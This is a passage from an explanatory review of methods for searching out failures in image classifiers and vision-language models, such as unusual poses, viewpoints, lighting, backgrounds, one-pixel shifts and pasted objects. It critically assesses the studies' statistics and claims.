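With only one observation, no noise and a starting uncertainty of 1, the formulas reduce to μ = k × y and σ = √(1 − k²), so an image affects the predictions for similar settings most. If the first image has a loss 0.5 above the expected level, the process predicts a loss 0.45 above that level for a very similar setting (k = 0.9), with an uncertainty of 0.44. For a very different setting (k = 0.1), it predicts a loss only 0.05 above that level, with an uncertainty of 0.99.

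The examiner must now decide where to look next. If it always chose the highest prediction, it would tend to get stuck near the first fairly bad image. If it always chose the highest uncertainty, it would explore well but ignore what it had found, since the losses y don't appear in the formula for σ². Srinivas and colleagues combine the two in an upper confidence bound,

bound(s) = μ(s) + w × σ(s)

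and choose the setting with the highest bound. The weight w determines how much the search favours unfamiliar settings.

For example, let the loss be 1 minus the probability of the correct class, which keeps the numbers positive and doesn't affect which image is worst. Setting A has a predicted loss of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and setting B has a predicted loss of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With a weight of 2, the bounds are

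A: 0.4 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.5

B: 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7

The examiner tries B, although A has the higher predicted loss, because the loss at B could turn out to be much higher. If it then measures a loss of only 0.25 at B, almost no uncertainty remains there, so B's bound drops to about 0.25 and A becomes the better choice.

Shu and colleagues ran this search with a public package, bayesian-optimization, and started it with two random images. The package's *Code Documentation*, which describes a later version, gives a default weight of 2.576. A search with that weight continues for a long time to try settings whose results are uncertain, so its last query may well be harmless. The same documentation lists a "max" property that returns the best value found, so the worst image for the model would have been easy to retrieve.

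The mathematical guarantee for this method also applies to the best point found, not the last. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the average gap between the values at the chosen points and the true maximum shrinks towards zero as the search continues, and the best point is at least as good as the average. But the guarantee is of little use for short searches in many dimensions. For a very smooth function of d factors, the bound on the average gap after T queries is roughly proportional to √((log T)^(d+1) / T). With nine factors and 500 queries, this expression is about 400, ignoring constant factors, while the largest possible gap between two probabilities is 1.

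A Gaussian process also slows down as the search gets longer. It uses a matrix with a row for every earlier query, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of rows. Going from 100 queries to 500 makes each prediction step take about 125 times as much computation. A policy-gradient examiner doesn't slow down in this way. *AutoODD* (2025) adds that, when there are many factors, a Gaussian process often rates several directions as equally promising, and the search may then stay too local.

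After testing, the trained recurrent network can produce more pictures of the kind that caused failures, while the Gaussian process estimates the loss across the whole space of alterations, including the parts where the model does well.

### The experiment

The seeds came from ShapeNet, a collection of 51,190 three-dimensional computer models of objects in 55 classes. Shu and colleagues used the graphics program Blender to render ten pictures of each training object, setting all 12 factors of the scene at random. They trained two classifiers on these pictures, AlexNet, a network from 2012, and ResNet34, a deeper one from 2016.

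During the examination, the researchers fixed the sun's three angles at random values because a tester can't move the sun. The examiner controlled the other nine factors.

| Factor | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the sun | 0 | 5 |
| Strength of the lamp | 0.3 | 1 |
| Distance of the lamp | 8 | 20 |
| Horizontal angle of the lamp | 0° | 360° |
| Vertical angle of the lamp | −90° | 90° |
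| Distance of the camera | 1 | 5 |
| Horizontal angle of the camera | 0° | 180° |
| Vertical angle of the camera | −90° | 90° |
| Rotation of the camera | 0° | 360° |

These ranges allow pictures from directly above and directly below. The formula requires that a person would give the same answer for every such picture, but the researchers report no test with human viewers. Their results suggest that some views were ambiguous. Barrels and bowls were among the easiest objects to make a classifier fail on, which the researchers attribute to both looking like a generic round shape from below. Wrong answers for those pictures may be partly due to the view rather than the classifier. Aeroplanes, which have distinctive features from every side, were harder to make a classifier fail on.

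For each class, the researchers chose the validation object to which the classifier gave the highest probability for the correct class. The formula requires a random sample, and the resulting 55 seeds are not one, so the score can't serve as an estimate for ShapeNet as a whole. The choice favours the classifier, which makes a large fall more striking than it would be for objects that the classifier barely recognised before any changes. If the researchers chose the objects separately for AlexNet and ResNet34, the two models were also tested on different sets of objects.

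The table shows the average probability that each classifier gave to the correct class after T rounds. T = 0 is the standard evaluation on random pictures.

| Classifier | Search method | T = 0 | T = 100 | T = 300 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 63.98% | 65.91% | 18.92% | 2.27% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.05% | 43.58% | 29.98% | 25.43% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.03% | 68.58% | 38.86% | 13.13% |
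| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.19% | 54.89% | 48.07% | 45.55% |

Both searches greatly reduced the probabilities. Bayesian optimisation made most of its progress in the first 100 rounds, while reinforcement learning made none in that period but then overtook it.

The examination also separated the two classifiers more clearly than the standard test. On the standard test (T = 0), ResNet34 was ahead of AlexNet by 4 to 5 percentage points. With only 55 seeds, chance alone can easily produce a gap of that size, and two T = 0 measurements of the same classifier differed by about as much (3.9 points for AlexNet and 4.8 for ResNet34). After 500 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, ResNet34 was ahead by 20 points.

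The table also indicates that the researchers reported the last loss, as their algorithm specifies, rather than the worst one found. AlexNet's probability rose from 63.98% to 65.91% during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but the lowest probability found so far can never rise. The lowest of 100 varied pictures would also normally be far below the average of random ones. The worst images found were therefore probably harder for the classifiers than the table suggests. This applies most to Bayesian optimisation, whose last query may have been exploratory.

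### The number of images

The comparison between the methods depends on what counts as a round. Algorithm 1 uses one image per round, so Bayesian optimisation gets 500 images per object over 500 rounds. Reinforcement learning updates its network with batches of 32 images, so if each round were one image, 500 rounds would allow only 15 complete updates.

Fifteen updates are almost certainly too few. Shu and colleagues trained the recurrent network with Adam, an optimisation method in which each update moves a weight by at most about the learning rate (Kingma and Ba, 2014, *Adam*). The learning rate was 0.001, so 15 updates could move a weight by about 0.015. For each factor, the network uses 30 hidden numbers between −1 and 1 to compute a score for each of 100 values, then converts the scores into probabilities. Changes to the weights of this last layer could shift a score by at most 30 ×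 0.015 = 0.45. Even if every other score moved just as far in the opposite direction, the probability of one value would rise only from 1% to about 2.5%. Changes in earlier layers could add to this, but it is hard to see how the examiner could have gone from nearly random choices to ones that left AlexNet with a probability of 2%.

The paper doesn't state this, but the figures make sense if each round of reinforcement learning was one update with 32 images. The examiner would then have seen about 16,000 images of each object, 32 times as many as Bayesian optimisation, and about 880,000 for all 55 objects. This also fits the table, which shows no progress after 100 updates, when a weight can have moved by at most about 0.1.

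On this reading, reinforcement learning gave the stricter result but isn't necessarily the better search method. After 500 images per object, Bayesian optimisation had lowered AlexNet's probability from 60% to 25%, while reinforcement learning would have completed 15 updates and still been close to its starting point. Bayesian optimisation would be preferable when images are expensive, for instance when a company charges for each query to its vision-language model. Reinforcement learning would be an option when images cost almost nothing and the search is long.

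### Less training data

The researchers next checked whether the examiner gives lower scores to models that should be weaker. They trained ResNet34 on 10, 5, 2 or 1 pictures of each object and examined each version for 200 rounds.

| Search method | 10 pictures | 5 pictures | 2 pictures | 1 picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 63.81% | 57.43% | 35.05% | 18.92% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 49.79% | 43.06% | 22.19% | 10.92% |

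Both methods ranked the four versions in the expected order. This is a useful sanity check but weak evidence about robustness, because the paper gives no scores on random pictures for the versions with less data. A classifier trained on one picture per object probably does badly on random pictures too. The reinforcement-learning scores may even mostly reflect ordinary performance, since 200 rounds lowered the score of the version with 10 pictures by only about 5 points from 69.03% at T = 0.

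The versions also differed in amount of training, not just amount of data. All of them went through their training pictures the same number of times, so the version with one picture per object had only a tenth as many training steps.

### A planted weakness

It is usually unclear what an examiner has missed, because nobody knows all of a model's weaknesses. Shu and colleagues therefore created a known weakness by training a ResNet34 only on pictures taken from between 30 degrees below and 30 degrees above the horizontal. The examiner could use the full range from −90 to 90 degrees and all its other factors, and it had no information about the gap in the training data.

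They then plotted 200 pictures of a can, half of them random and half from a 250-round reinforcement-learning search. They used t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The misclassified pictures formed two large groups, views from above and views from below, matching the two weaknesses the researchers had planted.

Planting a weakness is a good idea because it is among the few ways to test an examiner against a known answer, but this weakness was easy to find. The classifier was not trained on views from 120 of the 180 degrees in the camera's vertical range, so about two thirds of randomly chosen angles fall in the planted region. Ten random pictures would almost certainly include at least one from it. The evidence is also a single plot of one object, with no count of how many of the examiner's own pictures fell in each region. A weakness confined to 2 degrees, or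 to one combination of light and angle, would have better shown whether the search improves on random sampling.

### The order of the factors

The recurrent network chooses its factors one after another, so the order might influence what it finds. In principle, the product of conditional probabilities can describe every possible distribution over S with the factors in any order, but a short training run might still favour the early choices or the late ones.

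Shu and colleagues ran the search on a lamp twice, choosing the light settings first in one run and the camera settings first in the other. After 500 rounds, they plotted the last 50 pictures from each run and found that both runs had found the same weaknesses. They concluded that the examiner isn't sensitive to the order in which it chooses the settings.

Two runs on one object are weak evidence for this. A search that ends in the same place twice is reproducible, but it may be missing other weaknesses in the model, because its reward depends only on the loss.

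### Searching for strengths

The same program can search for the conditions under which a model does best. The tester only has to reverse the sign of the loss, which turns the maximum in the formula into a minimum. In the one example the paper shows, the examiner began with a piano that the classifier didn't recognise well and ended with a view to which the classifier assigned a 100% probability of "piano".

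Searching for the views a classifier handles best helps explain the failures found by searching for its weaknesses. If a classifier fails on a piano seen from below but identifies the same piano with high confidence from another angle, it has learned what a piano looks like, and the view caused the failure. If even the best view gives the correct class a low probability, the problem lies with the object or the class.

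### Comparison with random search

The experiment doesn't compare the examiner's results with the worst result from 500 random pictures of each object, which would be a fairer test than the average over random pictures in the T = 0 column. If a classifier fails badly under at least 1% of the permitted settings, 500 random pictures would miss all of those settings less than 1% of the time. The 2019 results therefore show that an examiner can learn to concentrate on failures, but not that it finds worse failures than random sampling would with the same number of images.

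Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues later made this comparison in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024). They tested a classifier that distinguishes dogs from everything else and is more than 99% accurate on ImageNet photographs. They used an image generator to generate pictures of dogs that varied in weather, place, time of day, colour and viewpoint, with 1,032 possible combinations. The classifier was 98% accurate on a white dog seen from the side on a sunny beach, and 66% accurate on a blue dog seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains.

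Le Coz and colleagues measured the accuracy for all the combinations beforehand, so they knew which 103 were the worst tenth. Bayesian optimisation found all of them after about 300 evaluations, by which point random choice would find about 30 on average. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the most damaging settings found so far, was also much more efficient than random choice. A standard method from software testing, which picks combinations to cover every pair or triple of attribute values, was hardly better than random choice. They also found that a simple linear model predicted the classifier's accuracy best when there were few observations, so a Gaussian process isn't essential.

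The advantage is smaller when the search is very short. *Where World Models Break* (2026) reports searches for failures in world models, which are programs that predict how a scene will develop. The searches chose from 12,016 candidate situations, and the researchers repeated each search from 64 starting points. After 16 queries, the worst failure found scored 1.370 on average with the upper-confidence-bound method and 1.368 with random search, which is no real difference. But the upper-confidence-bound method was better at finding the most serious failures. By the end of the runs, 41% of its searches had found a failure scoring at least 1.60, compared with 11% of the random searches. A newer method called BasinLens reached 55%.

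Reinforcement learning is also still used, now mostly to train models that write questions for vision-language models. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a model trained this way found 126 failures, a modest 16% more than the 109 found by the best alternative, a model that wrote questions without such training. The trained model also found failures in 11 skills that no other method had explored. Some of these appeared only late in training, after it had exploited the tested model's more basic weaknesses.

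## What can an examiner find when it controls a 3D scene?

An examiner that controls a 3D scene can find failures that depend on an object's pose, surface, surroundings or distance from the camera. Researchers have found all four kinds in image classifiers, and unusual poses also cause errors in many vision-language models. Many of the failures persist when someone sets up the same scene with real objects. In one comparison, though, a model that had failed on every rendered image got about half of the real photos right.

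### What a renderer offers a tester

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene's objects, their surfaces and positions, the lights and the camera. A tester who puts a mug in the scene knows the correct label without looking at the picture, provided the mug stays recognisable. Many renderers can also record which part of an object each pixel shows, so the tester can check whether the mug's handle was visible when the model failed.

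A renderer also lets the examiner change one factor and keep everything else the same. Photographs of a mug in a kitchen and a mug on a beach usually also differ in the light, the angle and the mug itself. A renderer can put the same mug at the same angle in both places.

The main drawback is that rendered pictures differ from photographs, and this difference may cause the model's error. Shu and colleagues left this question open in their tests on ShapeNet objects, because they trained and tested the models only on rendered pictures.

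### Debugging a classifier with 3DB

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, released a general program for testing vision models in rendered scenes. A test has five steps:

1. The tester collects 3D models of objects that the vision model should recognise, and environments to place them in.
2. The tester chooses the permitted changes. Some alter the scene before rendering, such as rotation or zoom, and others alter the finished picture, such as added noise.
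3. A search policy picks combinations of these changes for the program to render. The policy can be a simple grid or a method that the tester writes.
4. The tester loads the vision model, and the program records its answer to each picture.
5. A dashboard displays the failures, the results for each object and the averages over all objects.

3DB is an adversarial examiner only if its search policy uses the model's earlier answers. Leclerc and colleagues mainly studied average-case performance, so their percentages are not worst-case scores. They tested ResNet-18, a classifier with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, using 3D models of objects from 16 ImageNet classes.

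They first placed the objects in 20 environments at random positions, angles and sizes. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. The background affected accuracy much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

Leclerc and colleagues then tested a coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst in indoor and city scenes, though it should have done best indoors if it relied on typical surroundings. They attribute this to clutter, since accuracy was lower for backgrounds with more visible edges. Some backgrounds also led the classifier to name objects that weren't there. Its second most common answer for the mug was "birdhouse" by a pond and "traffic light" on a pavement. Each environment also lit the mug, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the background from that of the lighting.

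As in Wan and Wang's tests, some failures required a combination of changes. The classifier usually recognised the orange at a zoom factor of two, but not in one well-lit mountain scene.

Next, the researchers replaced the surfaces of eight objects with seven animal skins, making 56 combinations, such as a mug with zebra stripes. People usually name such objects by their shape. On pictures that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original surface, every skin reduced accuracy by 90–95%, and the new answers tended to match the skin. One exception was a pitcher, which the classifier most often called a "vase". The researchers suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape. Testing an ordinary new surface, such as plain red, would help show how much of the drop was due to the animal skins rather than to any change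 of surface.

The most detailed investigation began by mapping how accurate the classifier was when each part of the mug's surface was visible. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was in view. The researchers noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they tested whether the contents affected the classifier's answer. They filled the 3D mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and used only views that showed the inside. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid in only 20.7% of these views. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water made it more likely to answer "bucket", and adding milk made it more likely to answer "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher went from the hypothesis to this result in less than a day.

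### The mug and the bowl

The mug was a questionable choice for detailed tests, because the classifier rarely recognised it even in easy pictures. Before the experiments, Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in a simple pose on a white background. The table compares eight of the results with the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class.

| Object | Easy renderings | ImageNet photographs |
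|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

If a classifier fails on 87% of easy pictures of a mug, another failure in a cluttered kitchen is only weak evidence that the kitchen was the problem. The 408 environments can still be compared with one another, because the mug was the same in all of them. The liquid test also compares answers for the same view. But a classifier that barely recognises an object may change its answer after almost any alteration, so 20.7% may be an overestimate of how much the contents matter for a typical mug.

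The mug scored low partly because ImageNet has separate classes for "cup" and "coffee mug", and many people would accept either name. This can't explain why the bowl scored 66.5 percentage points lower than real photographs of bowls. The photographs show many bowls in their usual surroundings, while the renderings show one bowl on white. The cause could be that particular bowl, the missing surroundings or the quality of the rendering. A photograph of the real bowl on white paper would help distinguish between these causes.

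A simple precaution is to test the classifier on easy pictures of each object first and drop the objects it doesn't recognise. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 best. Their classifier, Inception-v3, recognised these objects in 83% of ordinary views, compared with its 77% accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

### Rebuilding the scenes in a real room

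Leclerc and colleagues also checked whether the classifier's failures in 3DB would occur with real objects. They made a detailed 3D model of a studio and used objects they had both physically and as 3D models. Some models came from an existing collection, and the team made others with a 3D scanner. They adjusted the surfaces by hand because scans reproduce metal and reflections poorly.

For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong, then set up all ten in the real studio. A phone app laid the rendered picture over the camera view so that they could move the object until the two matched.

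The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. It had failed on the renderings of half the chosen scenes, so the figure would have been about 50% if its results on renderings and photographs were unrelated. At least 70% of those failures recurred in the real room, because even if all the disagreements came from the failed scenes, 15% of all scenes would be only 30% of the failed half.

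Agreement was higher for objects made of simple materials, including the bowl and the mug, than for metal ones such as the hammer. The low scores for the bowl and the mug may therefore be due more to the objects themselves than to poor rendering.

The comparison is good evidence for failures caused by an object's pose and position in a carefully modelled room. It doesn't cover the outdoor backgrounds, animal skins or liquids. The liquid test would be easy to repeat with a real mug.

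### Searching for faces that a network fails to match

A face simulator lets a tester change features that are hard to vary in real people, such as the length of a nose. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues used one to test networks that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Such a network converts each picture into a list of numbers, measures how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

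The simulator made two pictures of each face, one from the front and one from the side. Both used the same settings for shape and skin, so the right answer was always "same person". But a person looking at the pictures might not always agree, because the search often found faces with features such as a tucked-in jaw, which is much easier to see from the side.

The examiner used policy gradient to move the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of settings towards settings that gave a low similarity. It stopped at the first failure or after 200 rounds.

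In a first test with 30 adjustable scene numbers, a network with 99.1% accuracy on real photographs matched 99 of 100 random faces, but the search found a failure in 64 of 100 runs. A second test covered four networks and raised the count to 62 adjustable numbers, including the angle of the head. The table compares each network's accuracy on 1,000 random faces with the share of 100 search runs that ended without a failure. Random optimisation is a search that takes random steps instead of learned ones.

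| Network and training method | Correct on random faces | No failure with random optimisation | No failure with learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ArcFace | 99.9% | 93% | 49% |
| ResNet50, CosFace | 99.9% | 86% | 57% |
| SE-ResNet50, ArcFace | 99.8% | 73% | 34% |
| MobileNet, ArcFace | 100% | 96% | 58% |

The learned search was clearly better than random optimisation, but it is less clear that it found more failures per picture than sampling random faces. The random-faces column counts single pairs of pictures, while the others count whole searches, so they can't be compared directly. For the first network, Ruiz and colleagues report 51 failures in 12,587 rounds of learned search, or about 4 per 1,000, against 1 failure in 1,000 random faces. A single failure is too few for a reliable ratio. When they sampled random faces from a wider distribution, which produced more extreme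 faces, the same network failed on about 7 in 1,000.

After finding a failure, the program could also map the region of failures around it. It divided the space of settings into a grid and tested the neighbours of the failed point. Whenever a neighbour also failed, the program added that point to the region and tested its neighbours in turn. A tester can then describe a range of unsafe settings instead of one face that caused a failure.

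Ruiz and colleagues tried this with only two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for skin, and found a failure region in just one of the four networks. Mapping a region takes far more work with 62 numbers, because every point has 124 neighbours. The result also doesn't settle whether failures are usually connected. Madan and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they plotted camera positions that caused errors.

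The researchers deliberately created a weakness in two networks to check that simulated faces can reveal weaknesses that come from real training data. They trained one network without photographs of faces turned far to one side, and the other without those turned far to the opposite side. Each training set kept about 90% of the original 491,000 photographs. They then compared both networks with a normal one on simulated faces, averaging the results over 25 identities.

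| Head position in the second picture | Loss of similarity, first side removed | Loss of similarity, second side removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully turned to the first side | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Facing forwards | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fully turned to the second side | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Each network's performance fell most on heads turned to the side missing from its training data. This shows that simulated faces can reveal a gap in a collection of real photographs, at least for head angle. But the researchers turned the heads step by step instead of using the learned search, so the result doesn't confirm that the networks would fail on real people with the unusual faces that the search found. They acknowledge that this is very hard to check, because it may be impossible to find a real person with nearly the same features.

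### Turning familiar objects

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3 on pictures of 30 objects from road traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in random positions. For the median object, it gave the right answer in only 3.09% of the pictures. The random positions included some far from the camera, and the correct answers were mostly for close objects, so this figure does not measure how often the model fails on pictures that a person could easily recognise.

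The tests of small changes are more informative. The researchers started with pictures that the classifier got right, then tried 100 random values for one factor at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis. Moving the object sideways by 2 pixels could also cause an error. Random changes to the forward or backward tilt caused errors in 83% of cases.

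Alcorn and colleagues found that other models also failed on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. The stronger evidence comes from YOLOv3, a program that locates objects in pictures and was trained on different photographs. It failed on 75.5% of these poses, but on only about 19% of poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They also present the 99.9% failure rate of AlexNet, an older network, as evidence that such failures transfer between models. But selecting the poses made almost no difference there, because AlexNet also failed on 99.67% of random poses of these objects.

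Training on unusual poses helped only with familiar objects. It cut AlexNet's error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but the error rate on seven new objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what those 30 objects look like from all sides, but not how to recognise rotated objects in general.

To compare the renderings with reality, the researchers collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and reproduced them with their 3D models. The classifier also failed on 98.3% of the renderings that reproduced unusual views. It recognised about 45% of the renderings of ordinary views, so the 3D objects were sometimes easier to recognise than the real ones. The researchers also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and found misclassified frames for all four.

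### Rebuilding a real object from photographs

A tester seldom has a 3D model of a particular real object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) built one for each object from about 100 photographs. It used a neural radiance field, a network that learns the colour and density at every point in space and can then render the object from new camera positions.

The reconstruction is never exact, and nobody can hold a camera at precisely the position that the search has found. The examiner therefore looked for a whole range of bad viewpoints. It chose a probability distribution p over camera positions to maximise

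E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ × H(p)

Here v is a viewpoint drawn from p, R(v) is the resulting picture, and L, f and y mean the same as in the worst-case score. H(p) is the entropy of p, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ sets its weight. A flaw in one reconstructed view is unlikely to cause errors across a wide range of views.

Dong and colleagues first used 100 synthetic objects, for which they could compare each reconstruction with the original 3D model. ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of images taken from random viewpoints. At the centre of the range found by the search, it misclassified 98% of the reconstructed objects and 91% of the originals. With λ at zero, these figures were 96% and 87%, so spreading out the viewpoints made the failures slightly more reliable.

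They then reconstructed eight real objects from phone photographs, searched for viewpoints that would cause errors, and filmed each object from near the viewpoint they found. ResNet-50 failed on 81% to 100% of the frames for each of seven objects, including a school bus, a shoe and a pineapple. It never failed on the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

The 100 frames for each object are nearly alike, so the 800 frames should be counted as eight results. The researchers don't report how often the classifier failed on the same objects from random viewpoints. If it failed from half of those viewpoints, as with the synthetic objects, it would fail on seven or more of the eight objects by chance about 4% of the time. The search therefore probably helped, but the sample is small.

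The researchers also made a fixed test set, ImageNet-V, from 10,000 of the viewpoints they found. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70–80% on ordinary views, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. Training against pixel perturbations or common distortions didn't help much. Each distribution in the search has a single centre, and Ruan (2023) points out in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that it therefore can't describe several separate groups of bad viewpoints.

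### Vision-language models and unusual poses

AdvDreamer, the program in *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), needs only one photograph. It cuts out the main object, fills in the background behind it and estimates the object's 3D shape. It can then rotate, move or resize the object and put it back into the scene. An image generator adds suitable shadows.

The search used the same evolution strategy as Madan and colleagues' camera search. In each of 15 rounds, it selected the ten pictures that least matched the correct label, then kept the five that looked most natural. A separate model, trained on 120,000 examples that GPT-4o had scored and volunteers had checked, judged naturalness. Even so, GPT-4o gave the final pictures only about 2.5 out of 5 for realism and for physical plausibility.

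The table shows the accuracy on the original photographs, after random changes, and at the centre of the range found by the search.

| Model and task | Original | Random change | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming objects | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, naming objects | 81.0% | 55.7% | 15.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, answering questions | 68.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering questions | 68.6% | 51.7% | 42.7% |
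| GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.3% |

The search made a large difference for the models that name objects, but less for GPT-4o, where random changes caused 19 of the 25 points of lost accuracy. One reason may be that the search couldn't use GPT-4o's own answers and instead looked for pictures that confused a different model, OpenAI's CLIP. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from the new pose and how much from the editing. Cutting out an object, rebuilding it and returning it to its original position would show how much the editing alone lowers accuracy, but the main results don't include that test.

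Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real objects in the poses the search had found to see whether the failures would persist.

| Model and task | Original photographs | Altered pictures | Real objects in similar poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, naming objects | 100% | 0% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | 83.3% | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | 100% | 25.0% | 45.1% |

Unusual poses clearly caused real errors, but the altered pictures exaggerated them, especially for OpenCLIP. The researchers attribute the gap to differences between the two kinds of picture and to variation in the camera position. ViewFool's failures persisted more reliably, perhaps because it had about 100 photographs of each object. AdvDreamer works from a single photograph, so it has to invent the back of the object.

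By 2024, some vision-language models had almost overcome the problem of unusual poses, at least in a simple test. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models rotated 3D objects on a plain background and asked which of two names was correct. People got 98.9% right, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7%. The GPT-4 and Claude models did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, and the best of five networks trained only for vision scored 70.1%. The selection of pictures was somewhat unfair to these vision networks, since another network had misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. On the other rotated pictures, the best vision network still scored only 82%.

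People also needed time to recognise rotated objects. When Ollikka and colleagues showed the pictures for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, human accuracy fell close to that of the networks. A tester who uses people to confirm that a pose is recognisable should therefore let them look for as long as they like.

Newer models still have trouble with changes of viewpoint in harder tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can judge how far a task has progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most did substantially worse when the two had different camera angles, and small and medium-sized models declined the most. Guiding the models through the reasoning improved even strong ones such as GPT-5 only modestly when the angles differed, and often made results worse when the angle stayed the same.

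*PROGRESSLM* compared fixed views and didn't search for the worst one, so its results probably understate what an examiner could find. The same applies to *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), which compared image encoders, the parts of vision models that turn a picture into numbers. Two of the encoders, SigLIP2 and TIPS, did substantially worse at extreme viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the best, but at extreme viewpoints it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands.

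## What can an examiner find by altering an existing photograph?

An examiner that alters photographs can find failures that depend on a shift of one pixel, an unexpected object, an unfamiliar background or a misleading surface. It needs no 3D model, so a tester can use almost any collection of labelled pictures. But a photograph doesn't record what lies behind an object or outside the frame, so the examiner has to invent whatever the alteration uncovers. The invented part may cause an error on the altered picture.

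### Shifts, rotations and brightness

A tester can shift a photograph one pixel by cutting a square out of a larger picture, then cutting a second square of the same size one pixel further to the right. The second square loses a column of pixels at the left edge and gains one at the right, and everything else moves one pixel to the left. A person wouldn't notice the difference.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two of the leading image encoders of the time. Shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed the encoder's output for about 40% of the test images. That output is a list of numbers representing the image, so the 40% is not a rate of wrong answers.

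Some networks are designed to be immune to cyclic shifts, in which the column that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Cameras don't produce such shifts, and Shifman and Weiss could still fool these networks 11% of the time with realistic shifts of one pixel. This fits the results of Madan and colleagues, whose search found failures after small camera movements even in a network they describe as truly shift-invariant. Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that lowers the success rate of one-pixel shifts to under 5% for the best models but reduces accuracy by about 1%.

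Unlike most alterations, shifts are often few enough for a tester to try them all. If the square may move by up to 10 pixels in each direction, it has 21 × 21 = 441 possible positions, and testing every one gives the exact worst-case score. Adding rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps raises the number of combinations to 26,901 per photograph, which makes a search worthwhile.

Rotations also have side effects. Turning a square photograph leaves four empty corners. The tester can fill them with black, which adds shapes that no camera would record, or crop them away, which enlarges the object. The turned pixels don't line up with the grid of the new picture, so the program blends neighbouring colours, which blurs fine detail. Turning a picture by 20 degrees and back again is a useful comparison, because it adds a similar blur without the rotation.

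A simple brightness change multiplies every colour value by the same factor. Values above 255 become 255, so bright areas such as clouds lose their detail. Shadows and reflections stay where they were, whereas a real lamp would create new ones. This may partly explain why strong darkening hardly affected recent VLMs in Saxena and colleagues' tests, while strong light was a serious weakness in Shu and colleagues' rendered scenes. The two groups also tested very different models.

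### Pasted objects

A tester can also cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, pasted a guitar in front of a monkey in a jungle. The network they tested mistook the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird. When they pasted in a motorbike or a bicycle, the network again mistook the monkey for a person, and it mistook the bicycle's handlebars for a bird. They suggest that the network's training images included people with musical instruments and birds in jungles, but never a monkey with a guitar.

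Three pictures can show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. For a larger test, Wang and colleagues pasted a few objects at random over photographs of vehicles, hiding between 20% and 80% of each vehicle. They never pasted one vehicle over another, because that could have made the correct answer unclear. The models had to find parts such as wheels and headlights, and none had been trained on partly hidden vehicles. When the pasted objects hid a large share of the vehicle, the deep networks did worse than a much simpler model that locates each part by combining votes from several visual features.

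Random pasting covers only a tiny fraction of the possible alterations. If an object has 10 parts, and each is either visible or hidden behind one of 5 other objects, there are already 6^10 (about 60 million) patterns.

A pasted guitar hides part of the monkey and also suggests a person. A tester can separate these effects by pasting a plain grey patch of the same shape, and by placing the guitar beside the monkey instead of in front of it. For a human comparison, *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) reports the accuracy of 165 people on whole and partly covered objects.

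| Covering | Correct answers by people | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 457 ms |
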